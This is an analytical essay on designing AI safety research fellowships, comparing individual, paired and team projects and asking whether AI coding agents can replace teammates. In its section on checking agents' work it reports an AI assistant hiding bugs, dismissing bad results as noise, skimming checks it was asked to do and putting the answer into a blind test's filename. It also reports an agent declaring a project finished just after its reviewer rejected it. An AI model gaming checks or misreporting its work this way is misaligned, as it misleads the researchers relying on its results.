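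The type of task also affected how much groups helped. Students learned more in groups when they used tutorials or practice programs (0.20) or learned a programming language (0.22). When they used exploratory software or general tools such as spreadsheets, the advantage was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. The advantage was also smaller for open-ended tasks (0.11) than for tasks with a fixed answer (0.22), although an earlier review concluded that groups were more productive on open-ended tasks. Research is exploratory and open-ended, so fellows may gain less from working in a group than the overall average suggests.

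The advantage of groups also depended on how teachers organised them. It was 0.21 when teachers used specific methods to make students cooperate, and −0.04, effectively zero, when they just encouraged students to work together. An earlier review of cooperative learning by Robert Slavin found that students learned most when they depended on each other and each was also individually accountable. Fellows who share one paper depend on each other, but they are individually accountable for learning only if somebody checks what each of them has learned.

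One finding suggests that groups save teachers time. Students working alone asked the teacher for help much more often than those in groups, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations. Only three comparisons measured this, but it makes sense, because a student with a partner can ask the partner first. Fellows who share a project may therefore need fewer meetings with their mentor and send fewer messages between them. The risk is that two beginners agree on a wrong answer that a mentor would have quickly corrected.

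Other reviews are more favourable to groups. Springer, Stanne and Donovan (1999), in *Effects of Small-Group Learning on Undergraduates in Science, Mathematics, Engineering, and Technology*, concluded that students in small groups achieved more, had better attitudes to learning and were more likely to continue with their courses. *Effectiveness of small-group learning pedagogies in engineering and technology education* (2018) found an advantage of 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 67th percentile. But it compared group work with traditional lectures as well as individual instruction, so much of the advantage could come from doing something active instead of listening, which a fellow with an individual project already does.

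Studies of pair programming, in which two people write code together at one computer, are closer to what fellows do all day. *The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) combined 18 experiments, most of them with students. Pairs wrote better code than individuals (0.33 standard deviations) and finished sooner (0.54). They also seemed to use more total working time (0.52), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

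The advantage in quality may not be real. Small studies with good results for pairs were suspiciously common, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. When Hannay and colleagues added six hypothetical missing studies to correct for this, the advantage fell from 0.33 to 0.07. They warn that the imbalance could have other causes, such as differences in how the studies measured quality.

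The largest of the experiments suggests that beginners benefit most from working in pairs. In it, 295 professional programmers modified one of two software systems, alone or in pairs. Pairs of junior programmers produced 73% more correct solutions than juniors working alone, while pairs of senior programmers produced 8% fewer than seniors working alone. On the more complex system, juniors working alone were correct 34% of the time, compared with about 85% for pairs of juniors and 81% for seniors working alone. Hannay and colleagues suggest that juniors do better in pairs because they have to explain their ideas to each other, which stops them getting lost in the details.

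Most fellows are junior researchers facing complex problems, so this result is encouraging for paired projects. But it measures how good the code was, and the juniors might have done no better the next time they worked alone. The extra correct solutions also took 112% more working time on the complex system. Fellows who share a project often divide up the coding and don't explain much to each other until they combine the parts. A pair could get more of this benefit by writing the most difficult code together and dividing up the rest.

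None of these studies tested people after three months of research. A fellowship could do this by giving every fellow the same individual task at the beginning and end of the program, then comparing the improvement of those who worked alone, in pairs and in teams. A short research problem like the one in Nanda's application would work better than the coding test MATS used for the winter 2023-24 round, because 40% of the fellows who got in had a perfect score on that test and couldn't improve on it. The research problem would take about 12 hours, or 2.5% of a full-time fellow's 480 hours.

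## Which design finishes more work

Fellowships count very different things as results, so comparing them requires a common scale. From lowest to highest, the grades of finished work are a write-up (such as a blog post, a report or documented software), a preprint, a workshop paper, and a paper at a main conference such as NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

These grades measure how far a project got, not how useful it is. One of the summer projects listed in MATS (2025) is a scenario in which the head of a leading AI company gives its models secret loyalties to seize power. Even if many people in government read it, it would still be graded as a write-up, because machine learning conferences rarely publish scenarios. A program with many governance fellows will therefore score lower, whatever the size of its teams.

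The same research can also move up the scale. A team might post a preprint in April, present it at a workshop in December and publish it at a main conference the following year. A program that counts its results in May will look worse than one that waits a year, but adding up all three appearances would count one project three times.

### Papers per project, per fellow and per mentor hour

A program's success rate also depends on whether it measures papers per fellow or the share of fellows who leave with a paper. If four fellows work alone and each has a 30% chance of finishing a paper, they produce 1.2 papers on average. If they share one project with a 70% chance of success, they produce 0.7 on average, but each fellow's chance of leaving with a paper rises from 30% to 70% because the paper counts for all four.

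A third measure uses the mentor's time. In the table below, the mentor spends an hour and a half a week on each project for 12 weeks, however many fellows work on it. The success rates are invented.

| Design for four fellows | Chance that each project finishes | Papers on average | Each fellow's chance of a paper | Total mentor hours | Mentor hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four individual projects | 30% | 1.2 | 30% | 72 | 60 |
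| Two paired projects | 50% | 1.0 | 50% | 36 | 36 |
| One team project | 70% | 0.7 | 70% | 18 | 26 |

The team has the highest success rate per project and per fellow and needs the fewest mentor hours per paper, but it produces the fewest papers. If the mentor spent the same 72 hours on the four fellows whichever design they used, the team would need about 103 mentor hours per paper and would lose its advantage in mentor time.

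More generally, let p be the chance that an individual project finishes and q the chance that a team project with n fellows does. The team gives each fellow a better chance of a paper whenever q is greater than p. It produces more papers on average than n individual projects only if q is greater than np, which is impossible when p is 1/n or more because q can't exceed 100%. For example, a team of four can produce more papers only if individual projects would fail more than three times out of four.

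In the example, a funder should still prefer the team if its paper is worth more than about 1.7 individual papers. That could easily be true if a main conference accepts the team's paper and the individual fellows write blog posts.

An applicant will probably care most about their own chance of a paper, and a program that is short of mentors will care about mentor hours. No program seems to publish both p and q, so nobody can fill in this table with real numbers. Programs also report their results with different denominators. LASR Labs gives a share of papers, while Neel Nanda gives a share of fellows.

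### Results from team projects

AI Safety Hub Labs, the forerunner of LASR Labs, gave five groups 12 weeks to write a preprint in the summer of 2023. AI Safety Hub lists 22 fellows, four or five to a group. They worked part-time or full-time, and the program couldn't afford to pay them. In its first account of the results, AI Safety Hub reported that NeurIPS workshops had accepted three of the papers and that the other two were under review.

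Robertson (2024), in *[AI safety research programme] LASR Labs*, a later email advertising the program, reported that four of the five groups had papers at NeurIPS workshops or at ICLR. The share of successful groups had risen from 60% to 80% just because more time had passed. The share of fellows in successful groups was 77% or 82%, depending on whether the fourth successful group had four members or five.

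This is a very good result for a 12-week program, but five groups is a small sample. If each group had only a 50% chance of success, at least four of the five would succeed about 19% of the time.

More recently, LASR Labs reported that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from its spring 2025 cohort, but didn't say how many papers there were. LASR Labs had three main-conference papers at NeurIPS 2025. If all three came from that cohort, its fellows must have written six papers, and there would have been 18 to 24 fellows. NeurIPS picked one of the three for a talk, and LASR Labs also won a best paper award at an ICML workshop that year.

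Six papers is again a small sample, and LASR Labs had an incentive to advertise its best cohort. It says other recent papers got into NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML workshops, but gives no success rate for any later cohort.

AI Safety Camp's list of its 27 tenth-edition projects gives a much fuller picture because it includes those with little to show (AI Safety Camp, 2025). The list shows a paper for four projects (15%) and something else, such as a series of posts, a poster, a website or some code, for another 20. It shows only a short closing talk for two projects and nothing for one.

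One of the four papers found that larger language models update their beliefs more consistently with the laws of probability. Another, which had been submitted to AAAI, a main conference, found that some models rely surprisingly heavily on punctuation. The other two were Abram Demski's paper on trust and a survey of methods for steering models. The list includes no conference acceptances, so it's safest to count all four as preprints.

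The count of four could be too low, since the camp made the list only a few months after the projects ended. One four-person team tested whether probes can detect deception in language models and submitted its results to a workshop after about six weeks, but the list doesn't include the outcome. A second team planned at least three papers, and part of a third team's summary reads like a paper's abstract. If all three teams succeeded, the total would be seven projects out of 27, or 26%.

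Some projects never aimed for a paper. In the one with no listed output, two people campaigned by making short videos and handing out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. Leaving out all four projects that aimed to stop or pause AI raises the rate only from 15% to 17%, so projects like this don't explain why it is low.

The success rate per fellow was even lower, at 11%. The 27 teams had 174 places, including leads. Of these, 21 were on teams with a paper, but two of those people weren't authors, which leaves 19. Sharing a project normally makes the rate per fellow look better, but the teams with 23, 16 and 10 members didn't list a paper.

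The denominator is also uncertain, because some of the 174 may have been helpers. AI Safety Camp lets people join only one team, because those who joined more usually dropped out of one, but it allows them to help other teams. Several names in the list appear on two teams.

The groups at AI Safety Hub Labs were about the same size as a typical AI Safety Camp team, worked for a similar number of weeks, and were also unpaid. Four out of five Labs groups got a paper into a workshop or conference, while at most about a quarter of the camp's teams wrote one. Team size can't explain this difference. A better explanation is that AI Safety Hub asked every group for a paper and gave each group a senior supervisor and a manager. Some of its fellows also worked full-time.

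In an online discussion about funding AI Safety Camp, one critic found only two papers from 2022 or later in a list of the camp's research, neither at a top conference. A former participant replied that the list had only eight papers in total, going back to 2018, so the rate hadn't fallen much. One of the organisers argued that project outputs are a poor measure of the camp, because most of its value comes from what people learn. That objection would also apply to comparing project designs by how much work they finish.

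There is some evidence that participants write more later on. For the assessment that the camp commissioned, researchers looked up 101 people from its fourth, fifth and sixth editions. They found that 67 had written something about AI or AI safety, including blog posts, and 48 had a publication. Of them, 21 first published on AI after the camp, with work separate from their camp project. Many would probably have published anyway, and the researchers thought that only eight had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

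The eleventh edition doesn't seem to have a list of outputs yet, so we can't tell whether the camp's success rate has changed.

### Results from individual and paired projects

Large teams are rare at MATS. Its summer 2025 round had 98 fellows, all of whom contributed to a poster session at the end. Of the 71 posters that MATS lists, 57 name one fellow, ten name two and four name three. Nanda's eight fellows presented four of the ten paired posters.

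Even with a list like this, it can be hard to tell who is working alone. Two of Alex Turner's fellows presented separate posters about nearly the same method, in which researchers generate training data with one prompt and train the model with another. They might later combine their results into one paper, which would turn two individual projects into a paired one. If successful projects tend to attract collaborators, shared projects will look more productive than they are.

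A poster is a weak test of whether a project finished, since every fellow was expected to have one. The best figures on publications come from the four-month extension that followed the ten-week main program of the winter 2023-24 round. About five months after the extension ended, MATS reported that 75% of the extension fellows had published their research as a paper, a blog post or a codebase.

MATS also gives a figure of 57% for more formal publications, but describes it in two ways. In its summary, MATS says that 57% of those who published had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of everyone. Later, it says that 57% of the whole cohort published a peer-reviewed paper. The cohort had 36 fellows, but only 16 answered one survey and 18 the other. If the 75% who published is a share of the 16, it is 12 people, and the two versions of the 57% figure differ by only about two people.

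These fellows were also a select group. They needed funding, a good research plan and an endorsement from their mentor, and 14 of the 50 who applied didn't get in. Fellows whose first ten weeks went badly were probably less likely to be endorsed, and may not have applied.

The extension seems to have been essential for many of the papers. Fellows generally felt that their research was only just gaining momentum at the end of the main program and was far from ready to publish. Many thought the extension was often the only time they produced anything outsiders could judge. Even after the extension, fellows were split equally among those whose output fell below, met or exceeded their goals.

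In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 68% of the 72 respondents had published alignment research during or since the program, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. The share of AI Safety Camp participants who had written something was almost the same, at two-thirds, but that figure includes any writing about AI, not only alignment research.

In MATS's selection data, the share with a publication was higher, at 80%, among those who finished with the winter 2024-25 extension phase. None of these figures separates individual projects from shared ones.

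Nanda makes the strongest claim, which is about his pairs. In his call for the round that began in January 2026, he wrote that all recent fellows from his 12-week phase had published their work at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML as co-first authors. Elsewhere in the call, he wrote only that the typical fellow does this. He doesn't say how many cohorts count as recent.

Pairing also means fewer papers to judge by, since eight fellows in pairs write four. If each pair had only a 50% chance of getting into a top conference, all four would succeed one time in 16. If every pair in two such cohorts succeeded, that would be much more convincing, because the chance would be one in 256.

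His pairs are nonetheless the most successful group here, and they seem to need little of his time. His weekly meetings with each pair add up to 18 hours over the 12 weeks, though that total leaves out messages, the trial phase and any help during an extension.

For comparison, fellows in MATS's winter 2023-24 round typically got about 20 hours of their mentor's time over ten weeks. If 43% to 57% of them published a peer-reviewed paper, mentors would have spent roughly 35 to 47 hours per paper, again not counting the extension. The true figure would be higher, because that publication rate covers only the fellows who continued.

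AI Safety Camp does far worse on a similar calculation. If each of its 27 leads worked ten hours a week for 14 weeks, together they spent about 950 hours per listed paper. But the leads spend much of that time on their own research, and they are less scarce than mentors are at MATS.

| Program and round | Fellows per project | Time allowed | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
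| AI Safety Hub Labs, 2023 | 4–5 | 12 weeks, part-time or full-time | Groups with a workshop or conference paper | 4 of 5 |
| LASR Labs, spring 2025 | 3–4 | About 3 months, full-time | Papers at NeurIPS | Half, perhaps 3 of 6 |
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | Median 5, including the lead | About 3 months, at least 10 hours a week | Projects that list a paper | 4 of 27 |
| MATS extension, spring 2024 | Not reported | 10 weeks, then 4 months | Fellows with a peer-reviewed paper | 43% or 57% |
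| MATS alumni, 2021–23 | Not reported | Up to about two years after the program | Survey respondents with any alignment publication | 68% of 72 |
| Nanda's recent fellows | 2 | 12 weeks, then often 3–12 months | Fellows with a main-conference paper | All, number not given |

### Why the programs' results are hard to compare

No two rows of this table measure the same outcome over the same period. Getting half of a LASR Labs cohort's papers into NeurIPS may well be a better result than getting work from 80% of groups into a workshop or conference, since most workshops are much less selective.

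The biggest problem is probably selection. Nanda's perfect record covers only the people who pass his trial, about a quarter of those who start it. In one round he also helped eight to ten people who didn't pass write papers, so perhaps half of those who started wrote some kind of paper. That is still impressive, but much closer to the other programs' results.

Selection alone can produce a large gap in completion rates. Suppose strong fellows finish a paper 60% of the time and others 20% of the time, whether they work alone, in pairs or in teams. A program where 80% of fellows are strong would have a completion rate of 52%, and one where 20% are strong would have a rate of 28%. If the first program used pairs and the second used teams, pairs would look nearly twice as productive.

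AI Safety Camp deliberately accepts less experienced people than MATS does. One of the camp's organisers argues that this is the point of the camp, because it gives a chance to talented people whom more selective programs miss. Some of them go on to MATS, which can then count their later papers as its own successes.

Extension phases also make the programs hard to compare. LASR Labs asks for a submitted paper within 13 weeks, while a MATS fellow may have nine months or more. Comparing the two at the end of the main program would favour LASR Labs, because many MATS fellows plan to finish later, but waiting a year would favour MATS, because it pays most fellows who want to continue. It would be fairer to count papers a year after each program started and divide by the total hours of paid work, but none of the programs publishes enough data to do this.

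Programs also differ in what they require fellows to produce. A team that must submit a paper will avoid questions that can't produce one in 12 weeks, and it will submit even if the results are unexciting. An individual MATS fellow can spend the same 12 weeks on a harder question and end up with a blog post. The higher acceptance rate at LASR Labs may be partly due to its paper requirement, which a program could just as easily impose on individual fellows.

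Pay seems less important. If workshop papers count, the unpaid 2023 groups did at least as well as any LASR Labs cohort with a known figure.

Mentor quality could matter much more than team size. Nanda had supervised more than 30 MATS papers before he made his claim, so he should be good at spotting a project that two newcomers can finish. His fellows might have published even if they had worked alone or in groups of four. Separating his effect from the effect of pairing would require an experiment in which the same mentor supervised teams of different sizes.

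Nearly all of these figures come from the programs themselves, and many depend on who answered a survey. Of the MATS alumni who could have responded, 72 (46%) did, and 68% of those had published. The true rate could be anywhere from about 31%, if none of the others had published, to about 85%, if all of them had. It is probably somewhat below 68%, since alumni who had published had more reason to reply.

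Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many papers a program caused, because a program that admits experienced researchers will have a high publication rate even if it does nothing for them. In the same survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS. Fellows can only guess at this, though, and the 78% includes those who answered only "possibly".

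### Comparing projects within one program

Comparing projects in the same round removes many of these problems. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for papers, but two of the lists allow a rough one.

In AI Safety Camp's tenth edition, one of the seven teams with two to four members listed a paper (14%), as did two of the eight with five members (25%) and one of the 12 with six or more (8%). These results don't support the idea that adding people makes a part-time team more likely to publish. But they are hardly evidence, because there were only four papers and moving one to a different group could change the order.

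At MATS, shared projects did better on a different measure, invitations to give spotlight talks. The program invited fellows from ten projects in its summer 2025 round, based on the research plans they had written midway through. Matching the talks to the posters shows that five were individual projects and five were shared.

| Projects in MATS's summer 2025 round | Posters | Spotlight talks | Share with a talk |
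|---|---|---|---|
| One fellow | 57 | 5 | 9% |
| Two or three fellows | 14 | 5 | 36% |

If MATS had chosen the ten talks at random, shared projects would have got five or more only about 2% of the time. The 14 shared projects had 32 places for fellows and got about one talk for every six places, while individual projects got one for every 11. In the worked example, by contrast, sharing a project reduced the total output.

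However, one of the five shared projects is hard to classify because its poster lists three fellows but its talk lists only one. Counting it as an individual project would leave four shared projects with a talk, a result that would happen by chance about 8% of the time.

A spotlight talk also doesn't show that a project was finished, because MATS chose the talks based on plans. Two or three people may write a better plan without being more likely to finish the project. The mentors who grouped fellows together may have had better projects to start with. Fellows weren't assigned to projects at random, so stronger fellows may have found partners more easily.

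The 71 posters would make a much better test if someone looked up which of them led to papers. The session was in August 2025, so most of the posters that will ever lead to papers should have done so by now. The researcher would record the grade and date of each result and which fellows were authors, then compare individual projects with shared ones in the same research track. They should also repeat the analysis without Nanda's four pairs, which make up more than a quarter of the shared projects and had already passed a much tougher selection.

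The problem would remain that fellows and mentors choose whether to share a project. A program could solve it by asking mentors to propose projects that would suit either one fellow or two, then drawing lots to decide how many fellows each project gets. With 50 projects of each kind and true success rates of 50% and 70%, the test would detect the difference only about half the time, so a clear answer would probably take more than one round.

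### How long it takes to get up to speed

Alex Altair has run both kinds of program. He led a project at AI Safety Camp and later ran a paid fellowship at his research group, Dovetail. In both, participants spent most of their time getting up to speed. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a program's length could affect output more than the number of fellows per project.

If every fellow needed 100 hours to learn enough to contribute, an AI Safety Camp fellow who works ten hours a week for 14 weeks would have 40 hours left to contribute. A MATS fellow who works full-time for 12 weeks would have 380.

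| Project | Total hours | Hours left after getting up to speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, five people | 700 | 200 |
| MATS, one fellow | 480 | 380 |
| MATS, two fellows | 960 | 760 |
| LASR Labs, four fellows | 1,920 | 1,520 |

The team of five at AI Safety Camp has far more hours in total than the MATS fellow but about half as many useful ones. A sixth person would add only 40 useful hours. If the five worked four more weeks at the same pace, they would gain 200, doubling the team's useful time.

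This calculation is a little unfair to teams, because a project lead already knows the subject and teammates can each learn a different part of it. But 100 hours may be far too low, since Altair found that preparation took up most of a paid fellowship as well.

If he is right, an extension phase is especially valuable. A fellow who continues for another six months can spend nearly all of those 1,000 or so hours on the research itself, while a program that starts again with a new team has to repeat the preparation. That fits the experience of the MATS fellows who were only gaining momentum after ten weeks. It may also help explain why Nanda's pairs publish so reliably, because by the time they begin their main project, they have spent five weeks learning his methods and working with other fellows.

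## Whether AI coding agents replace teammates

A coding agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the results and continue without a person approving every step. If agents can do what a teammate does, one fellow may be able to finish a project that used to need a team. But agents are much better at some of a teammate's jobs than at others. Teammates write code, run experiments, bring skills the others lack, criticise plans and expect each other to meet deadlines.

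### Supplying a missing skill

The most useful experiment comparing AI with a human partner took place at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. The published version covers 791 people who attended one-day online workshops between May and July 2024. 309 people worked alone and 482 worked in pairs, each with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

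Participants had to develop an idea for their own part of the business, such as a new product or package. Those with AI received an hour of training and then used a tool built on GPT-4. Evaluators who didn't know how each participant had worked scored each idea from 1 to 10.

| Who developed the idea | Ideas | Quality compared with one person without AI, in standard deviations | Share in the top 10% |
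|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did at least as well on average as pairs without it, using half the labour. Adding a human partner barely raised the average for people who already had AI. Pairs with AI produced more of the very best ideas, but their lead over individuals with AI was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.061).

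AI also made up for missing expertise. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. Among people who rarely worked on new products, AI improved the quality of their ideas by 0.32 standard deviations, while working in a pair improved it by 0.02. The estimate for pairs is very imprecise.

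One fellow in Team Shard from January to March 2026 had never used a GPU, the kind of processor that runs most AI experiments, before joining the MATS fellowship. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the coding, and the fellow was soon using 32 GPUs at once to finish in half an hour what would have taken two GPUs eight hours. A few years earlier, a newcomer might have needed an engineer on the team to do this.

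However, a product idea is much easier to produce in a day than a research result. The evaluators judged written proposals, and nobody had to build the product or test whether it would sell, whereas a research idea has to hold up in experiments. Most of the pairs hardly knew each other and had only one day together, so they had little time to learn to use each other's strengths. But GPT-4 is far weaker than the models fellows use now, and participants used it to discuss and write proposals, not to run experiments.

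### Doing the research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on something much closer to a fellowship project. They took research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question was whether changing a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can control its personality. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data has changed. The papers had seven and four authors, so both were team projects.

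Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and extra money for GPUs. The agents reviewed earlier research, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People helped with logistics, such as passwords and a bug in the software that ran the agents, but did none of the research engineering.

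Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled what the human authors had first tried. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too quickly. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. When later results were disappointing, the agents narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which made many of the same mistakes. It also spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

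Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some members of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team plans to test newer models, which may do better.

The agents also had no researcher directing them. A fellow directing an agent could notice that a dataset was too small or insist on trying another method, but this only helps if the fellow has better judgement than the agent. A new fellow may not, even with an equally new teammate. A mentor probably does, so agents seem much closer to replacing a junior engineer than to replacing a mentor.

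The Procter & Gamble experiment also suggests that AI helps less with choosing between ideas than with producing them. Every person or pair came up with five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with roughly 37% for those with AI and 20% for a random choice. The groups with AI still ended up with better ideas because their original five were better. A bad choice can do more harm in research, since a fellow may spend the rest of the program on it.

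### Checking the work

When agents write more code, someone has more code to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code.

By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. The main estimate in He et al. is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

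The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The company increasingly relied on AI to review the code.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

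The share of changes with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total number of changes also tripled, the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

This didn't cause an obvious drop in quality, since the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed about the same. But a software company has customers who complain when its product breaks, while a bug in research code can produce a believable number that the team may publish without noticing the error.

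Public code for AI research shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for who contributed the code, so it may have more to do with the people who use AI than with AI itself. *On Autopilot?* (2026), which also looked at open-source software, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review.

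The Team Shard fellow found that Claude's work needed a lot of checking. Claude wrote working code very quickly, but it tended to hide bugs, dismiss bad results as noise and approve poor datasets after barely looking at them. When the fellow asked it to check 150 responses for some behaviour, it would often look at fewer than 10% of them. It also struggled with blind tests. When asked to have a second agent guess what behaviour a dataset showed, Claude would put the name of the behaviour in the filename.

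This limited how much work the fellow could give to agents. The fellow once tried running four serious experiments at once, each with its own agent, and all four had critical logical flaws because nobody could keep track of them properly. Running two at a time was manageable. Agents therefore take work to coordinate, and a fellow with four of them has some of the same problems as the lead of a large team.

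If one fellow can typically supervise at most two experiments at once, a pair can supervise four. They can also check each other's data and results, which takes care and knowledge of the project more than research experience. A fellow working alone could ask an AI model from another company to do some of this checking, as the Team Shard fellow later planned to. Different models may catch different mistakes, but someone still has to decide which is right.

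### Criticism and deadlines

AI reviewers can already find many of the flaws in a research plan. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to get AI reviews of their drafts, and the reviews caught many of the problems that human graders later raised. For example, both the AI reviewer and the human grader of the personality paper criticized the agent for hand-picking the traits it studied.

The AI reviews mixed the most damaging criticisms with many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. The most lenient review tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave this too much weight. A fellow tired of a project could easily do the same, whereas a teammate who disagrees is harder to ignore. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good one.

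Other people can also know things that an agent can't look up. The Team Shard fellow avoided two dead ends by talking to other fellows, who knew that researchers elsewhere were already working on the same ideas. But these conversations happened over dinner with people on other projects, so they didn't depend on having a teammate.

Agents are least convincing as a source of accountability. In Kirgis and colleagues' work, one agent declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. A fellow can easily set up an agent to send reminders, but ignoring them doesn't let anybody down.

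AI may still make working alone more pleasant. At Procter & Gamble, people working alone with AI reported a larger increase in enthusiasm, energy and excitement than people working alone without it, by 0.46 standard deviations. Pairs without AI also reported a larger increase than people working alone without it, by 0.27. But participants reported these feelings on the day of the workshop, and the novelty could wear off long before the end of a 12-week project.

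### One fellow or several

Agents are much cheaper than people. By April 2026, the average developer in He and colleagues' study was using $856 worth of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code each month, about 13% of the monthly stipend that MATS pays a fellow. If agents let one fellow do the work of two, a program with enough mentors could fund almost twice as many projects.

Whether one fellow can finish in 12 weeks depends on how much of the project is work that agents speed up. Suppose a paper takes 800 hours, half for coding and running experiments and half for choosing what to test, interpreting the results and writing. Suppose also that agents speed up only the coding and experiments, and that checking their work adds 100 hours.

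| Speed of coding and experiments with agents | Weeks for one fellow, with no extra checking | Weeks for one fellow, with extra checking |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 15 | 17.5 |
| Five times as fast | 12 | 14.5 |
| Ten times as fast | 11 | 13.5 |

Without agents, the project would take one fellow 20 weeks. With no extra checking, agents would have to make the coding and experiments five times faster for the fellow to finish on time. With the extra checking, the fellow couldn't finish on time however fast the agents are, because the rest of the work alone would take 500 hours, or 12.5 weeks. A pair could finish in under nine weeks even if agents only doubled the speed, assuming the work divided perfectly.

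These numbers are invented. Agents can also help with the writing and some of the analysis, and a fellow could choose a smaller project or one where mistakes are easy to spot. Fellowship projects also usually start with new code, which seems to suit agents. He and colleagues found that AI increased developers' output by 44% in newer codebases but by about 12% in older ones, where the effect wasn't statistically significant.

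The Team Shard fellow's project still took a long time, even with a teammate as well as the agents. The two spent about five of the 12 weeks exploring ideas, then submitted a paper to NeurIPS during the extension phase. They also asked for $3,000 on top of the $1,000 per fellow per week that MATS budgeted for computing.

Faster experiments can also make a teammate more useful, because fellows who run more experiments between mentor meetings can waste more work on one bad assumption. Team Shard's mentors reviewed progress on Thursdays, and the fellow sometimes learned then that a full day's work could never have succeeded. A teammate who knows the project can point out the problem the same morning.

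The need for independent checking is a better argument for a second fellow than for a third or fourth, since a pair is enough. Much of the benefit of a larger team comes from dividing up the coding and experiments, work that agents do well. Larger teams may still make sense if their members have very different skills, or if the program has too few mentors to supervise more projects.

LASR Labs offered fellows in its summer 2026 round "cutting-edge guidance on automating research workflows", but it has kept its teams of three or four. Fellows could use the time they save to attempt more ambitious papers or to repeat each other's most important experiments, a check that a team with a 12-week deadline might otherwise skip.
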